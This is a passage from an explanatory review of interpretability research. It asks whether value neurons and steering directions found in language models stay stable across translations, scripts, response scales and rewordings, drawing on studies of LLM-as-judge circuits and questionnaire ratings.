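| Free text, prompted | +1.12 | +0.80 | +1.23 | +1.27 | +0.78 | +1.04 |

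The averages include English. Without it, the gains on the six-point scale are still 1.71 and 2.15, so the directions lose little of their effect in translation. The gains in Spanish are even larger than in English, perhaps because the unsteered scores left more room to rise. Across values and models, steering helped less where the unsteered score was already high, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic and −0.74 for prompted directions. (Part of that correlation is automatic, because the gain is the steered score minus the unsteered one.)

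On the six-point scale, the effects are weakest in Chinese and Korean. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a vector meant to improve performance in other languages. The vector worked less well the more the languages' internal representations differed.

Transfer is less dependable in the other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrinsic directions raised questionnaire scores by 1.14 to 1.52 points in Chinese, Spanish and French but by only 0.44 in Korean. When the researchers doubled the steering strength, the questionnaire scores fell by 0.29 in Chinese and 0.59 in Korean, but the free-text scores rose in both languages. The steering may have disrupted the model's ability to pick a grade in those languages, and it probably didn't reverse the values.

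This is clearer in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the lower steering strength, its Korean questionnaire scores fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points whichever direction the researchers added, and amplifying any of the three groups of neurons had the same result. Because the drop was the same for every edit, it provides little evidence about values. The model's free-text scores in Korean hardly moved.

The neuron edits also transferred to other languages, though unevenly. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the shared neurons found with English answers raised scores by 0.91 points in Chinese, 1.50 in Korean, 1.65 in French and 1.85 in Spanish. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 1.07 points in English but only 0.16 in Korean.

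### Why this isn't a repeated search

These results show functional transfer, meaning that a direction found in English affects answers in Korean. As with ValueLocate's edits and the PVQ, they don't show that a new search would select the same neurons. The effect of adding a direction to the residual stream doesn't depend on which neurons would normally have produced it.

The Korean search could also find different top neurons even if the English direction worked almost perfectly in Korean. Suppose the ideal Korean direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the English one, and the effect of steering is proportional to the added vector's component along the ideal direction. The English direction would then have 90 per cent of the full effect, but the two lists of top neurons could still differ on almost half their entries, as in Illustration 4.

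The neuron edits are slightly better evidence because they multiply activations. Multiplying zero has no effect, so at least some of the English neurons must be active when Qwen2.5-7B works in Korean. A Korean search could still miss them if they were equally active for answers that do and don't express the value.

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse transfer, from Chinese to other languages. They studied the same twelve Chinese social values as Hu and colleagues, using dilemmas that a language model wrote around topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. Reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, and language students checked the translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic. Each value direction was again a difference of averages, this time between the choice that upholds the value and the choice that violates it. Directions from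 the Chinese text raised agreement with the values in all five other languages. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the languages partly share their value representations.

Before steering, the effect of language depended on the model. Qwen3-8B chose the option that upheld the value with an average probability of 62 to 63 per cent in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian on a measure of agreement. A neuron-level method that the study used for comparison raised Mistral-7B's agreement by 15.5 points in Chinese but lowered it by 6.1 in Russian, where the score had much less room to rise.

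### Separate searches for the same fact

Some research on factual recall searched for neurons in each language separately. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are now of historical interest.

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues located the neurons for each fact once with an English question and once with a Chinese one. They called the neurons that appeared in both sets "language-independent knowledge neurons". In multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, most of these were in the last one or two layers. The study doesn't report what share of all knowledge neurons were language-independent.

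If only a small share of neurons appeared in every language, the result would be hard to interpret, because each search misses some shared neurons and each added language gives another chance to miss them. If searches in seven languages each detected 70 per cent of a fully shared set, only 8 per cent of the set would appear in all seven.

Chen and colleagues then suppressed or amplified the shared neurons. A score of 2 on their success measure means that an edit changes an unrelated fact as much as it changes the target.

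| Neurons edited | English facts, BERT / GPT | Chinese facts, BERT / GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.4 / 2.5 | 7.2 / 8.9 |
| Found in the other language only | 2.1 / 2.4 | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| Both languages' neurons, one set after the other | 3.8 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 3.7 |

The shared neurons did far better than the alternatives on Chinese facts. On English facts, they barely beat neurons from the other language, and sequential editing, which edits both sets in turn, worked better. Sequential editing was weaker only for Chinese, though the study presents it as the weaker method overall.

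Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, extended the search to seven languages and 7,849 facts, each worded several ways. They gave each neuron a "language-agnostic" score rather than requiring it to pass in every language. This score works like the pooled score for reworded facts but also penalises variation across languages. The selected neurons were again most common in the last few layers, and this paper doesn't report their overall share either.

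Erasing these neurons in LLaMA3-8b removed the right answer in 68 per cent of cases, averaged over the seven languages. The figure was 50 per cent for neurons found by separate searches in all seven languages, and 41 per cent for random neurons. But erasing the first set also changed the answers to about 90 per cent of unrelated questions. This edit damaged the model broadly, so much of its success across languages may have little to do with the fact in question. The high figure for random neurons also suggests this.

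The scoring formula may be part of the problem. As printed, it rescales each neuron's scores so that its strongest language gets 1 and its weakest gets 0. This discards the size of each neuron's contribution, so a neuron that hardly matters in any language could rank as high as one that matters a lot.

In a side experiment, Cao and colleagues used a single wording per language instead of several, and their edits had only 82 to 87 per cent of their usual effect on the probability of the right answer. When they kept the several wordings but replaced the cross-language score with a simple intersection, the edits kept 90 to 94 per cent of their effect. Pooling wordings therefore helped more than the cross-language score did. The simple intersection still used all seven languages, so this doesn't mean that wording matters more than language.

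### The same sentence in another script

English and Korean differ in script as well as vocabulary, and script alone can change which units a search selects. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated script from language by rewriting sentences in Latin letters. They searched for units (feed-forward neurons and sparse autoencoder features) that are active mainly for one language, using an entropy score like the one Hu and colleagues used for Chinese social values.

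Writing a Hindi sentence in Latin letters keeps the same words in the same order, yet the search selected largely different units for the two versions. Across languages with non-Latin scripts, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of units was usually below 0.3. Overlap with the units for English was close to zero, so the Latin letters didn't simply make the model treat the text as English. For Hindi, even removing the accent marks from the romanised text led to a largely different set.

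Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. The selected units therefore seem to depend more on which tokens appear than on how they combine into a sentence.

The main results come from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but Verma and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Those models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it doesn't fully explain the low overlap.

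Editing neurons had more mixed results. Switching off the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity on Hindi by 2.8, compared with 1.1 for random neurons. This supports the study's claim that neurons unaffected by surface changes matter most for producing text. The romanisation experiment supports it less clearly. Setting the neurons common to both scripts to their average activations for English changed perplexity on Hindi by only 5 per cent, while the same edit to neurons found only with the native script made the model switch to English.

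These units don't show how value neurons would behave, because the search looked for units that prefer one language. It would therefore exclude a neuron that responds to wealth in every language. ValueLocate's contrast between two poles would remove neurons that are active for all Hindi text. But a neuron tied to the Hindi tokens for "rich" would be more active for one pole, so the method could still select it.

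Suppose two searches, one in each script, both return 1,000 neurons. If 600 respond to the value and are the same in both, while the other 400 in each list respond to particular tokens, the overlap is

600 / 1,400 = 0.43.

More than half of the combined list would differ even though the neurons for the value hadn't changed at all.

### Language brings culture with it

Translation may also evoke the norms of the people who speak the language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the influence of language from that of culture. They used Wikipedia text to find neurons specific to each of six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They repeated the search with texts about the associated cultures, including proverbs, fairy tales and statements based on value surveys, such as the German for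 "Family is important in my life". Both searches kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

On average, 56.7 per cent of a culture's neurons were not among the neurons for its language, which Namazifard and Galke see as evidence that culture is partly separate from language inside the models. The other 43 per cent were language neurons. Random selection from the whole model would produce an overlap of about 1 per cent at most, so the two sets are strongly connected. Some of the 57 per cent may also be language neurons that narrowly missed the cut-off in the Wikipedia search. Comparing searches on two halves of Wikipedia would help to estimate how many.

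In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off neurons specific to one culture also tended to affect scores for related cultures. Two languages could therefore share value neurons because their speakers have similar norms, rather than because the model represents the value independently of language.

Models' answers to moral questionnaires also differ significantly between languages, according to *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), though the comparisons with English were not consistently significant. If a model has learned that Korean and American writers treat wealth differently, it may be right to use different neurons for the two versions of the portrait. A low overlap would then reflect a real difference in what the question evokes, and forcing the neurons to match would remove something the model had correctly learned.

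### Controls for a translated search

Before interpreting a low overlap, a researcher needs to know whether the translation preserved the meaning. One common check is back-translation, translating the text into the other language and back, then comparing the result with the original. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to a dictionary of moral vocabulary and used a separate language model to measure similarity.

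| Language | Similarity after back-translation |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.68 |

The study translated single word stems, which are harder to translate than sentences because they have no context. PVQ items are sentences, so their scores could well be higher. Back-translation can also miss a change in meaning. If "rich" becomes "riche" in French and returns as "rich", the check will show a perfect match even if the French word has different associations.

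Back-translated items would be more useful as search texts. Suppose the English and Korean searches have an overlap of 0.2. If a search with the back-translated English also overlaps the original English search by only 0.2, changes in phrasing or content could account for the whole drop. If that overlap is 0.6, the Korean language, its script or the norms it evokes must explain much of the drop.

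Romanised Korean would help isolate the effect of the script, because it keeps the language and the wording. The researcher would first have to check that the model gives similar ratings to both versions, as its training data probably contains much less Korean in Latin letters. Serbian would avoid this difficulty, since people ordinarily write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

To test for cultural norms, a researcher could vary the country and the language separately. One portrait might describe a man in Seoul and another a man in Chicago, each in English and in Korean translation. If the neurons change with the city but stay the same across languages, the cause is probably cultural. If they change only with the language, the cause could be the script, the vocabulary or norms that the model associates with Korean text wherever the man lives.

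The comparison also needs a measure of noise. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how to get one, although it made its comparison within one language. It found tens of thousands of neurons in each model that responded differently to pairs of sentences about morality than to pairs about other norms. It then split the moral pairs into two random halves and looked for neurons that responded differently to the two halves. In 25 of 28 combinations of model and question format, it found at most two, but in three Qwen models it found 900 to 1,100. A difference of 1,000 neurons between English and Korean would therefore be far above the noise in most of these models, but could be noise in those three.

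## Changing the response scale

A model's answers can show much the same pattern on two response scales. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It either chose one of three ways of handling emotions or rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to use each. The links between the characters' personality traits and their preferences were largely the same on both scales.

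But similar answers could still come from different neurons. The closest test of this comes from research on models as graders, since developers now widely use one model to mark another's work. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five open models the same items twice, once with a 1–5 rating and once with yes/no or category labels. They used five tasks:

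- **CoLA:** is a sentence grammatical?
- **MNLI:** does one sentence follow from another?
- **STS-B:** do two sentences mean the same?
- **RewardBench:** is a reply helpful?
- **Yelp:** is a review positive?

The two scales sometimes produced different judgments. Google's Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

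### Tracing the connections behind a grade

The search uses pairs of prompts with the same template and the same number of tokens. In the grammar task, one prompt quotes a correct sentence and the other an incorrect one, and both ask for a rating from 1 to 5, so any difference in the rating must come from the quoted sentence. The target is the probability-weighted average rating, which would also suit PVQ items.

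The search looks for connections that carry this difference from one component to a later one. A component is an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) or a whole feed-forward block. The direct method would be to run the model on the second prompt, replace what one component sends to another with what it sent on the first prompt, and see how far the rating moves. But Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task, so Feldhus and colleagues estimated the effects with edge attribution patching:

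1. Run the model on both prompts and record every component's output, S₁ on the first prompt and S₂ on the second.
2. On the second prompt, calculate how much the average rating would change if each component's input changed slightly. A single backward pass through the model gives this gradient, g, for all components.
3. Score each connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the receiver's gradient: score = m × (S₁ − S₂) · g. Here m is 1 if the first prompt gets the higher rating and −1 if the second does, which stops pairs in opposite order from cancelling out.
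4. Combine the scores from all the pairs and keep the highest-scoring connections, usually 200.

For example, if a head's output changes by 0.5 in a direction where each unit adds 0.2 to the rating, the connection's score is 0.1. When a connection carries information between tokens, the score also depends on how much one token attends to the other.

The estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, so Feldhus and colleagues checked the estimate directly. They ran each model on the second prompt and restored only the top connections to their values from the first. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

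### A shared part and two branches

Feldhus and colleagues propose that the parts shared by the rating circuit and the label circuit form the judgement, and they call these parts the "latent evaluator". They call the remaining parts "task formatters", which they think turn the judgement into a digit or a word.

Of the 17 attention heads analysed in Gemma-3-12B's circuits for grammar, three were shared between ratings and yes/no answers, nine appeared only with ratings and five only with yes/no answers. (The appendix lists seven of the last kind, which would make 19 heads in all.) The Jaccard overlap is 0.18, which is far above chance, since random sets of these sizes drawn from the model's 768 heads would rarely share even one. Still, most of the heads appeared with only one scale. For sentence similarity, 10 of 25 heads were shared.

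In the final layers, the circuit depended more on the response scale than on the task. The circuit for rating similarity overlapped more with the circuits for rating grammar, inference and helpfulness than with the circuit for yes/no answers about similarity. This fits the idea that ratings and yes/no answers have separate output branches.

It is less clear that the shared part is an evaluator. The shared part is defined as the intersection of the circuits, and any two overlapping circuits have an intersection, whether or not that intersection forms a judgement. Feldhus and colleagues also report that the shared part found with a short list of connections always lies within the one found with a longer list, but this must be true because the longer lists contain the shorter ones.

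The three shared heads for the grammar task are all in the last three of 48 layers and mostly pass information from the end of the instruction to the position where the answer begins, so they could be part of a common route to the output. The heads' roles also depend on the task, since four of the nine heads that appeared only with ratings in the grammar task were shared in the similarity task.

To test what the shared part does, Feldhus and colleagues disabled more and more of its connections, and ratings collapsed. Accuracy on questions about medical knowledge also fell in Qwen2.5-7B, from 78 to 48 per cent, but it fell to 20 per cent when they disabled an equally large random set of components. So the shared part matters less for knowledge than many other components do, but it does more than grading. In the same model, circuits for answering general-knowledge questions that need some reasoning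 included 76 to 90 per cent of the shared part. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that such questions also require evaluation, but a more general role in answering questions would also explain the overlap.

### How rewording changed the circuits

Feldhus and colleagues also repeated the search with reworded instructions for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on three tasks. The studies of value neurons lack this control. The first version changed only the instruction, for example to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The second also rephrased the question and renamed the labels in front of the text, for example changing "Sentence:" to "Input:".

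For Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, the top 200 connections under the first rewording overlapped with the original top 200 at 0.75. The same-wording ceiling was 0.65 to 0.70, and random sets stayed below 0.05. The table gives overlaps for the top 100 connections because the ceiling is available for every task at that size.

| Model and task | Same wording, two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
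|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. But in four of the six rows, the overlap is 0.08 to 0.18 lower for rewording than for resampling.

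In the other two rows, the overlap is higher than the supposed ceiling, probably because the ceiling comes from comparing small halves with different sentences, while the reworded searches seem to have used the full set each time. If so, the ceiling is too low for this comparison, and rewording has a larger effect than it appears to. A fairer test would search one half of the sentences with the original wording and the other half with the new wording.

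Renaming the labels lowered the overlap by a further 0.10 to 0.25, according to Feldhus and colleagues. Individual results ranged more widely, from no loss to a loss of 0.44. The lowest overlap was 0.18, for similarity in Qwen2.5-7B with only 50 connections. Circuits for different grading tasks overlap by 0.24 to 0.49, so in this case new wording changed the top connections at least as much as a new task would. The new labels may not account for the whole drop, since this version also rephrased the question.

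The choice of search method also had a large effect, as in other studies of circuits. A close variant of the method found connections that overlapped with the original ones by 0.42 on average. In a small test with ten pairs, the overlap was only about 0.02 to 0.03 for a method that tests connections one at a time.

### Moving a judgement between scales

If the shared components carry the judgement, moving their activations from one scale to the other should transfer the judgement too. Feldhus and colleagues recorded these activations while a model gave an item a high rating, then inserted them while the model answered a label prompt about an item that deserved a negative answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed to the positive label. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

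| Model | Grammar | MNLI | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25* | 4 | – | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

In Qwen2.5-7B, at least 99 per cent of answers changed in four of the five tasks. The model kept answering with labels and never printed "5", so the inserted activations did more than make a digit more likely. But in the other four models, fewer than 10 per cent of answers changed in 11 of the 19 combinations tested.

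Feldhus and colleagues believe the judgement is stable but the output branches are fragile. On MNLI, they found that Gemma-3-27B's label branch spreads its support over three labels, which makes it harder for any one label to become the answer. But Qwen2.5-7B chooses among the same three labels and almost always changed its answer. The reviews require only a yes or no answer, yet almost no answers changed in the Gemma models or Llama. For these cases, they suggest that the branches become more selective in larger models.

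For similarity in Qwen2.5-14B, the transfer changed few answers, but it had some effect, raising the probability of the positive label from almost zero to 16 per cent. For MNLI in Gemma-3-27B, the probability stayed at 8 per cent, which could mean that the branch did not use the judgement or that the inserted pattern had no meaning on the new scale.

Transfer from labels to ratings worked less well. The average rating rose for most items in 17 of 24 combinations, but in all but two combinations the model's top choice reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7 per cent of cases. For grammar in Qwen2.5-7B, inserting a confident "yes" lowered the average rating from 2.29 to 1.65.

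### Is the shared part tied to the scale?

A steering experiment from the same study can be used to test the explanation based on fragile branches. Feldhus and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the difference in the shared components' activations between items that deserved high and low grades. They added twice this direction while a model rated the similarity of sentences. The direction came from ratings in another task in one condition and from yes/no answers about similarity in the other.

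| Model | Average rating before steering | After steering with ratings from another task | After steering with yes/no answers from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

A direction from ratings of grammar or inference pushed similarity ratings close to 5, but a direction from yes/no answers to the same question either barely raised them or lowered them. Feldhus and colleagues see this as further support for their split, because they think the output branch can't turn a yes/no judgement into a rating.

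But both conditions use the same rating branch, and it responded well to directions from other rating tasks, so a fragile branch can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that the shared components represent a yes/no judgement at least partly differently from a rating. The evidence comes from a single task, and an average direction may lose information that the full pattern contains. Qwen2.5-7B's results in the transfer test suggest that some of the judgement carries over between scales. For the other models, an evaluator that is partly specific to the scale explains the results at least as well as a stable one with fragile branches.

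A search for value neurons can return the same components on two response scales even if they work differently on each. Researchers would then need to check whether an edit that raises the wealth rating on the six-grade scale also makes a "yes" answer more likely.

### From grading to self-description

The study's units are much larger than neurons. When Feldhus and colleagues merged the shared parts for grammar, MNLI and similarity, three of the five models had no attention heads left, only two to eight feed-forward blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two searches could select the same block without having any neurons in common.

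The tasks also differ from questionnaires. Whether a sentence is grammatical has a correct answer, whereas the PVQ asks for a self-description. Rating reviews is the closest to a matter of opinion, and the transfer almost never worked on that task outside the Qwen models. Even then, the model is only judging how positive someone else's text is. Feldhus and colleagues leave open how models handle highly subjective judgements.

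The method would also need some adaptation, because it relies on pairs of items whose correct grades are opposite, and "It is important to him to be rich" has no correct grade. A researcher could use ValueLocate's contrast between opposite roles instead, but the search might then find neurons for following the role rather than for the model's own value.

### Digits, agreement and places in a list

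A search that uses PVQ ratings as its target could also pick up neurons that relate only to the form of the answer. ValueLocate and NeVA largely avoid this problem because neither targets ratings.

Some units respond to digits. Feldhus and colleagues examined Gemma-3-12B's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a network that imitates a block using features that are easier to interpret. In the grammar task, most of the top features indicated that a number was coming next, whatever the rating. Comparing high and low ratings should cancel these features out, because they are equally active in both. But one feature in the last layer responds to the digits 1 to 3 in ordinary text and is also more active for ungrammatical sentences. A feature like this could remain after the comparison and be mistaken for part of the judgement.

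Agreement words cause a similar problem for directions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of steering on yes/no questions about a model's character depends on whether "Yes" or "No" expresses the trait. In some datasets, such factors account for much of the variation in steering's effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the preference for certain answer tokens persists even when the training data is balanced. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. All seven gave directions that worked on average, but these often differed from each other.

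Other units track an option's place in a list. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes attention heads in Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, that promote the letter of the correct option. They seem to rely partly on a general feature for the "Nth item in a list". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides multiple-choice answering into choosing an option and then attaching its symbol, much like the proposed split between evaluator and formatter. The heads may matter less for numbered grades, since *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that their behaviour doesn't fully carry over to labels other than A to D.

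These examples involve heads, features and directions, so they don't prove that a PVQ search would select neurons of the same kind. But research on models' ratings of themselves gives further reason for concern. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with linear probes for the same four states. The rating was most closely associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, although the probe scores taken at the same moment did not. This could happen if some neurons raise the rating whatever the question.

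Martorell and Bianchi also found that just asking for a rating shifted the probe scores a lot. A question about the length of the model's previous reply shifted them as much as a question about its feelings. They tested only one wording and one scale, and feelings aren't values, but a neutral question like the one about length would be a useful control. A researcher could ask the model to rate the length of the PVQ portrait from 1 to 6 and search for the neurons behind that answer. Any of those neurons that also turn up in the search for wealth neurons probably have more to do with rating than with wealth.

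A search for value neurons could also look more stable than it is if it picks up neurons for the answer. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models how strongly they agreed with political statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. They reworded the statements, for example from active to passive, and also negated them. They then replaced activations at the last token before the answer with those from the original statement. Replacing whole-layer outputs from the middle of the model onwards restored the original answer best, and the pattern was similar for all kinds of rewording.

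Huang and colleagues conclude that the rewordings largely share a path to the score. But replacing the last layer's output at this token must restore the answer, because the prediction depends only on that output. They acknowledge that their method finds where a change is enough to restore the answer, not where the effect of the rewording begins. A search for value neurons scored at the same token could find the shared final steps of this path under every wording, even if the model had judged the portraits in different ways.

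Changing the coding and the polarity together would help distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how five idealised neurons would affect the wealth score. A plus means the neuron raises the score, a minus means it lowers it, and a zero means it has no effect. Numbers appear in ascending order, and "yes" comes before "no".

| What the neuron promotes | 6 means "very much like me" | 1 means "very much like me" | Yes/no | Yes/no, negated portrait |
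|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 6 | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| The first option | − | + | + | − |
| The word "yes" | 0 | 0 | + | − |
| Agreement in any form | + | + | + | − |
| Wanting to be rich | + | + | + | + |

Only the neuron for wanting to be rich raises the score in all four versions. The negated portrait is needed to distinguish it from a neuron that increases agreement with any statement. But models don't always handle negation well. Huang and colleagues found that negated and opposite statements produced more contradictory answers than the other rewordings did. Before using the last column, a researcher should check that the model's own answer reverses when the portrait is negated.

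## What an unstable result would mean

Suppose a researcher searches for wealth neurons with the original portrait and again with a reworded one, keeps the six grades the same, and gets two lists that barely match. The mismatch could be noise, or the searches could have found neurons that respond to a particular wording. The model may have no stable representation of the value, or it may spread the value over so many neurons that each search finds different ones. The new wording may also change the question slightly.

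### A noisy method

If two searches with the original portrait disagree as much as a search with the original and a search with the rewording, the rewording has added nothing to the disagreement, and noise is the simplest explanation. If noise is the cause, using four times as many prompts should increase overlap both within and between wordings, because it halves the sampling error.

A noisy search should also return neurons that are less effective, as well as different. There is some evidence of this for circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from resampled prompts reproduced the model's behaviour less accurately than circuits from paraphrased prompts, with average errors of 0.44 and 0.15 respectively. However, the two averages cover different tasks, as do their overlap figures.

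However, low agreement between repeated searches can hide an effect of wording, because a rewording then has little agreement left to reduce. If the overlaps are equally low with and without rewording, the search is poor, but wording may still matter. The researcher has to improve the search and compare again. Wu and colleagues did this for circuits and found that the differences between templates remained after they improved the scoring. They also checked that the more stable circuits accounted for the model's behaviour about as well as the old ones. This check is needed because a search could become more stable by consistently selecting irrelevant parts.

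### Wording-specific machinery

Three findings together would support the claim that a model uses different neurons for different wordings: searches with the same wording find similar neurons, searches with different wordings don't, and editing the neurons found with one wording hardly changes the answers to another. Chen and colleagues' factual results fit the last two, but they didn't measure how closely searches with the same wording agree, so they can't establish the first.

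Even all three findings together would not show which part of the process differs. A model has to read "rich" and "wealthy" with at least partly different neurons, because the tokens differ. The same later neurons could then determine how much wealth matters. A search across every layer would list both the early and later neurons, so the lists for the two wordings would differ even though the later neurons were the same. If a layer-by-layer comparison shows differences only in the early layers, the wording probably affects only how the model reads the portrait.

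Failed edits are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they aren't conclusive either, because other neurons that can do the same job could make up for the loss of the edited ones.

### A stable value spread over many neurons

Each layer adds up the outputs of its neurons, so many different sets of neurons can push the residual stream in the same direction. Suppose 2,000 neurons each raise the wealth rating by about the same small amount, and a search keeps the 200 with the highest scores. Tiny differences will decide which 200 those are. If the choice is effectively random, two searches will share about

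200 × 200 / 2,000 = 20 neurons,

which is a Jaccard overlap of 20 / 380, or 0.05. Yet editing either list would have much the same effect. On this explanation, the lists of neurons change with the wording, but the value direction stays the same and edits transfer.

The steering experiments by Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. They added their five moral directions at various strengths while 14 models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and direction, the ratings rose roughly in proportion to the strength, even though they had not adjusted the directions to the questionnaire. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering had not simply disrupted the models.

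The count of 68 is limited evidence, because a combination passed if even one layer gave a steady rise. Small pushes in almost any direction also tend to change a rating in proportion to their strength. The size of the effect is more informative, especially when compared with the effect of random directions.

A researcher who finds different neurons every time can always say that the value must be spread more widely. To make that claim testable, she should state beforehand which direction should carry over and how large an effect the edits should have.

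### Rewordings that change the meaning

The European Social Survey's new portrait no longer mentions expensive things, so a model might reasonably treat it as a different question. If a change in meaning explains why the neurons differ, people's answers should shift too, and rewordings closer to the original should produce more overlap between neurons.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, show how to check whether rewording an item changes people's answers. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each item in the 40-item PVQ. Three students answered the originals and the paraphrases, and gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, although three people is a small sample, and they may have remembered their earlier answers.

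Even if people agree that the paraphrases mean the same thing, a model may still interpret them differently. But the claim that a model interprets every paraphrase differently, even when people don't, is hard to distinguish from the claim that it uses mechanisms specific to each wording.

### No stable value representation

The most far-reaching explanation can be written as a short argument:

1. If the model had a stable representation of how much wealth matters, then neurons, directions or edits found with some wordings would carry over to a new one.
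2. None of them does.
3. Therefore, the model has no such representation.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is doubtful. The model might represent the value in attention heads, in a non-linear pattern that no single direction captures, or at a token the researcher didn't examine. Inconsistent answers would make the conclusion more plausible, because it would be hard to argue that a model has a stable value if nothing in its behaviour were stable.

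The table compares the predictions of the five explanations with those of stable value neurons.

| Explanation | Searches with the same wording | Searches with different wordings | Directions carry over | Edits transfer | Answers across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value neurons | Agree | Agree as much | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| Noisy method | Disagree | Disagree as much | Possibly | Possibly, but weakly | Either |
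| Wording-specific machinery | Agree | Disagree | No | No | Either |
| Value spread over many neurons | Either | Disagree | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| Changed meaning | Agree | Disagree | Partly | Partly | Differ, as people's do |
| No stable value | Either | Disagree | No | No | Inconsistent |

A model that uses different neurons for each wording can look identical inside to one with no stable value, so researchers would have to tell them apart by their answers. A model that gave the same rating under every wording, but used separate neurons each time, would have a stable tendency without a shared mechanism. Some people would call that tendency a value because it guides the model's answers across situations. A developer would still have trouble changing it by editing one set of neurons.

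### Three invented results

The figures in this section are invented to show how the predictions work in practice. All lists are the same length. If two lists have a Jaccard overlap of J, the share of each list that is also on the other is

2J / (1 + J).

Dividing this share for different wordings by the share for the same wording gives a rough estimate of what fraction of the underlying neurons the wordings have in common. Like the earlier ceiling formula, this estimate assumes that each search misses neurons at random and never picks a wrong one.

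| Case | Overlap, same wording | Overlap, different wordings | Shared part of list, same wording | Shared part of list, different wordings | Estimated neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 75% | 71% | 95% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 75% | 26% | 35% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 33% | 31% | 92% |

Suppose the researcher also runs a transfer test, which measures the effect of one wording's neurons on answers to the second wording. These neurons might have 90 per cent of the effect of the second wording's own neurons, or 10 per cent.

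In **Case A**, the two lists are very similar. Transfer of 90 per cent is what we would expect from stable value neurons, at least for these two wordings. The neurons could still be tied to high ratings in general, so the researcher needs to test them on another value. Transfer of 10 per cent would be surprising, given how similar the lists are. Most likely, the neurons that influence the answer are among the few that differ, and the shared ones only respond to the topic.

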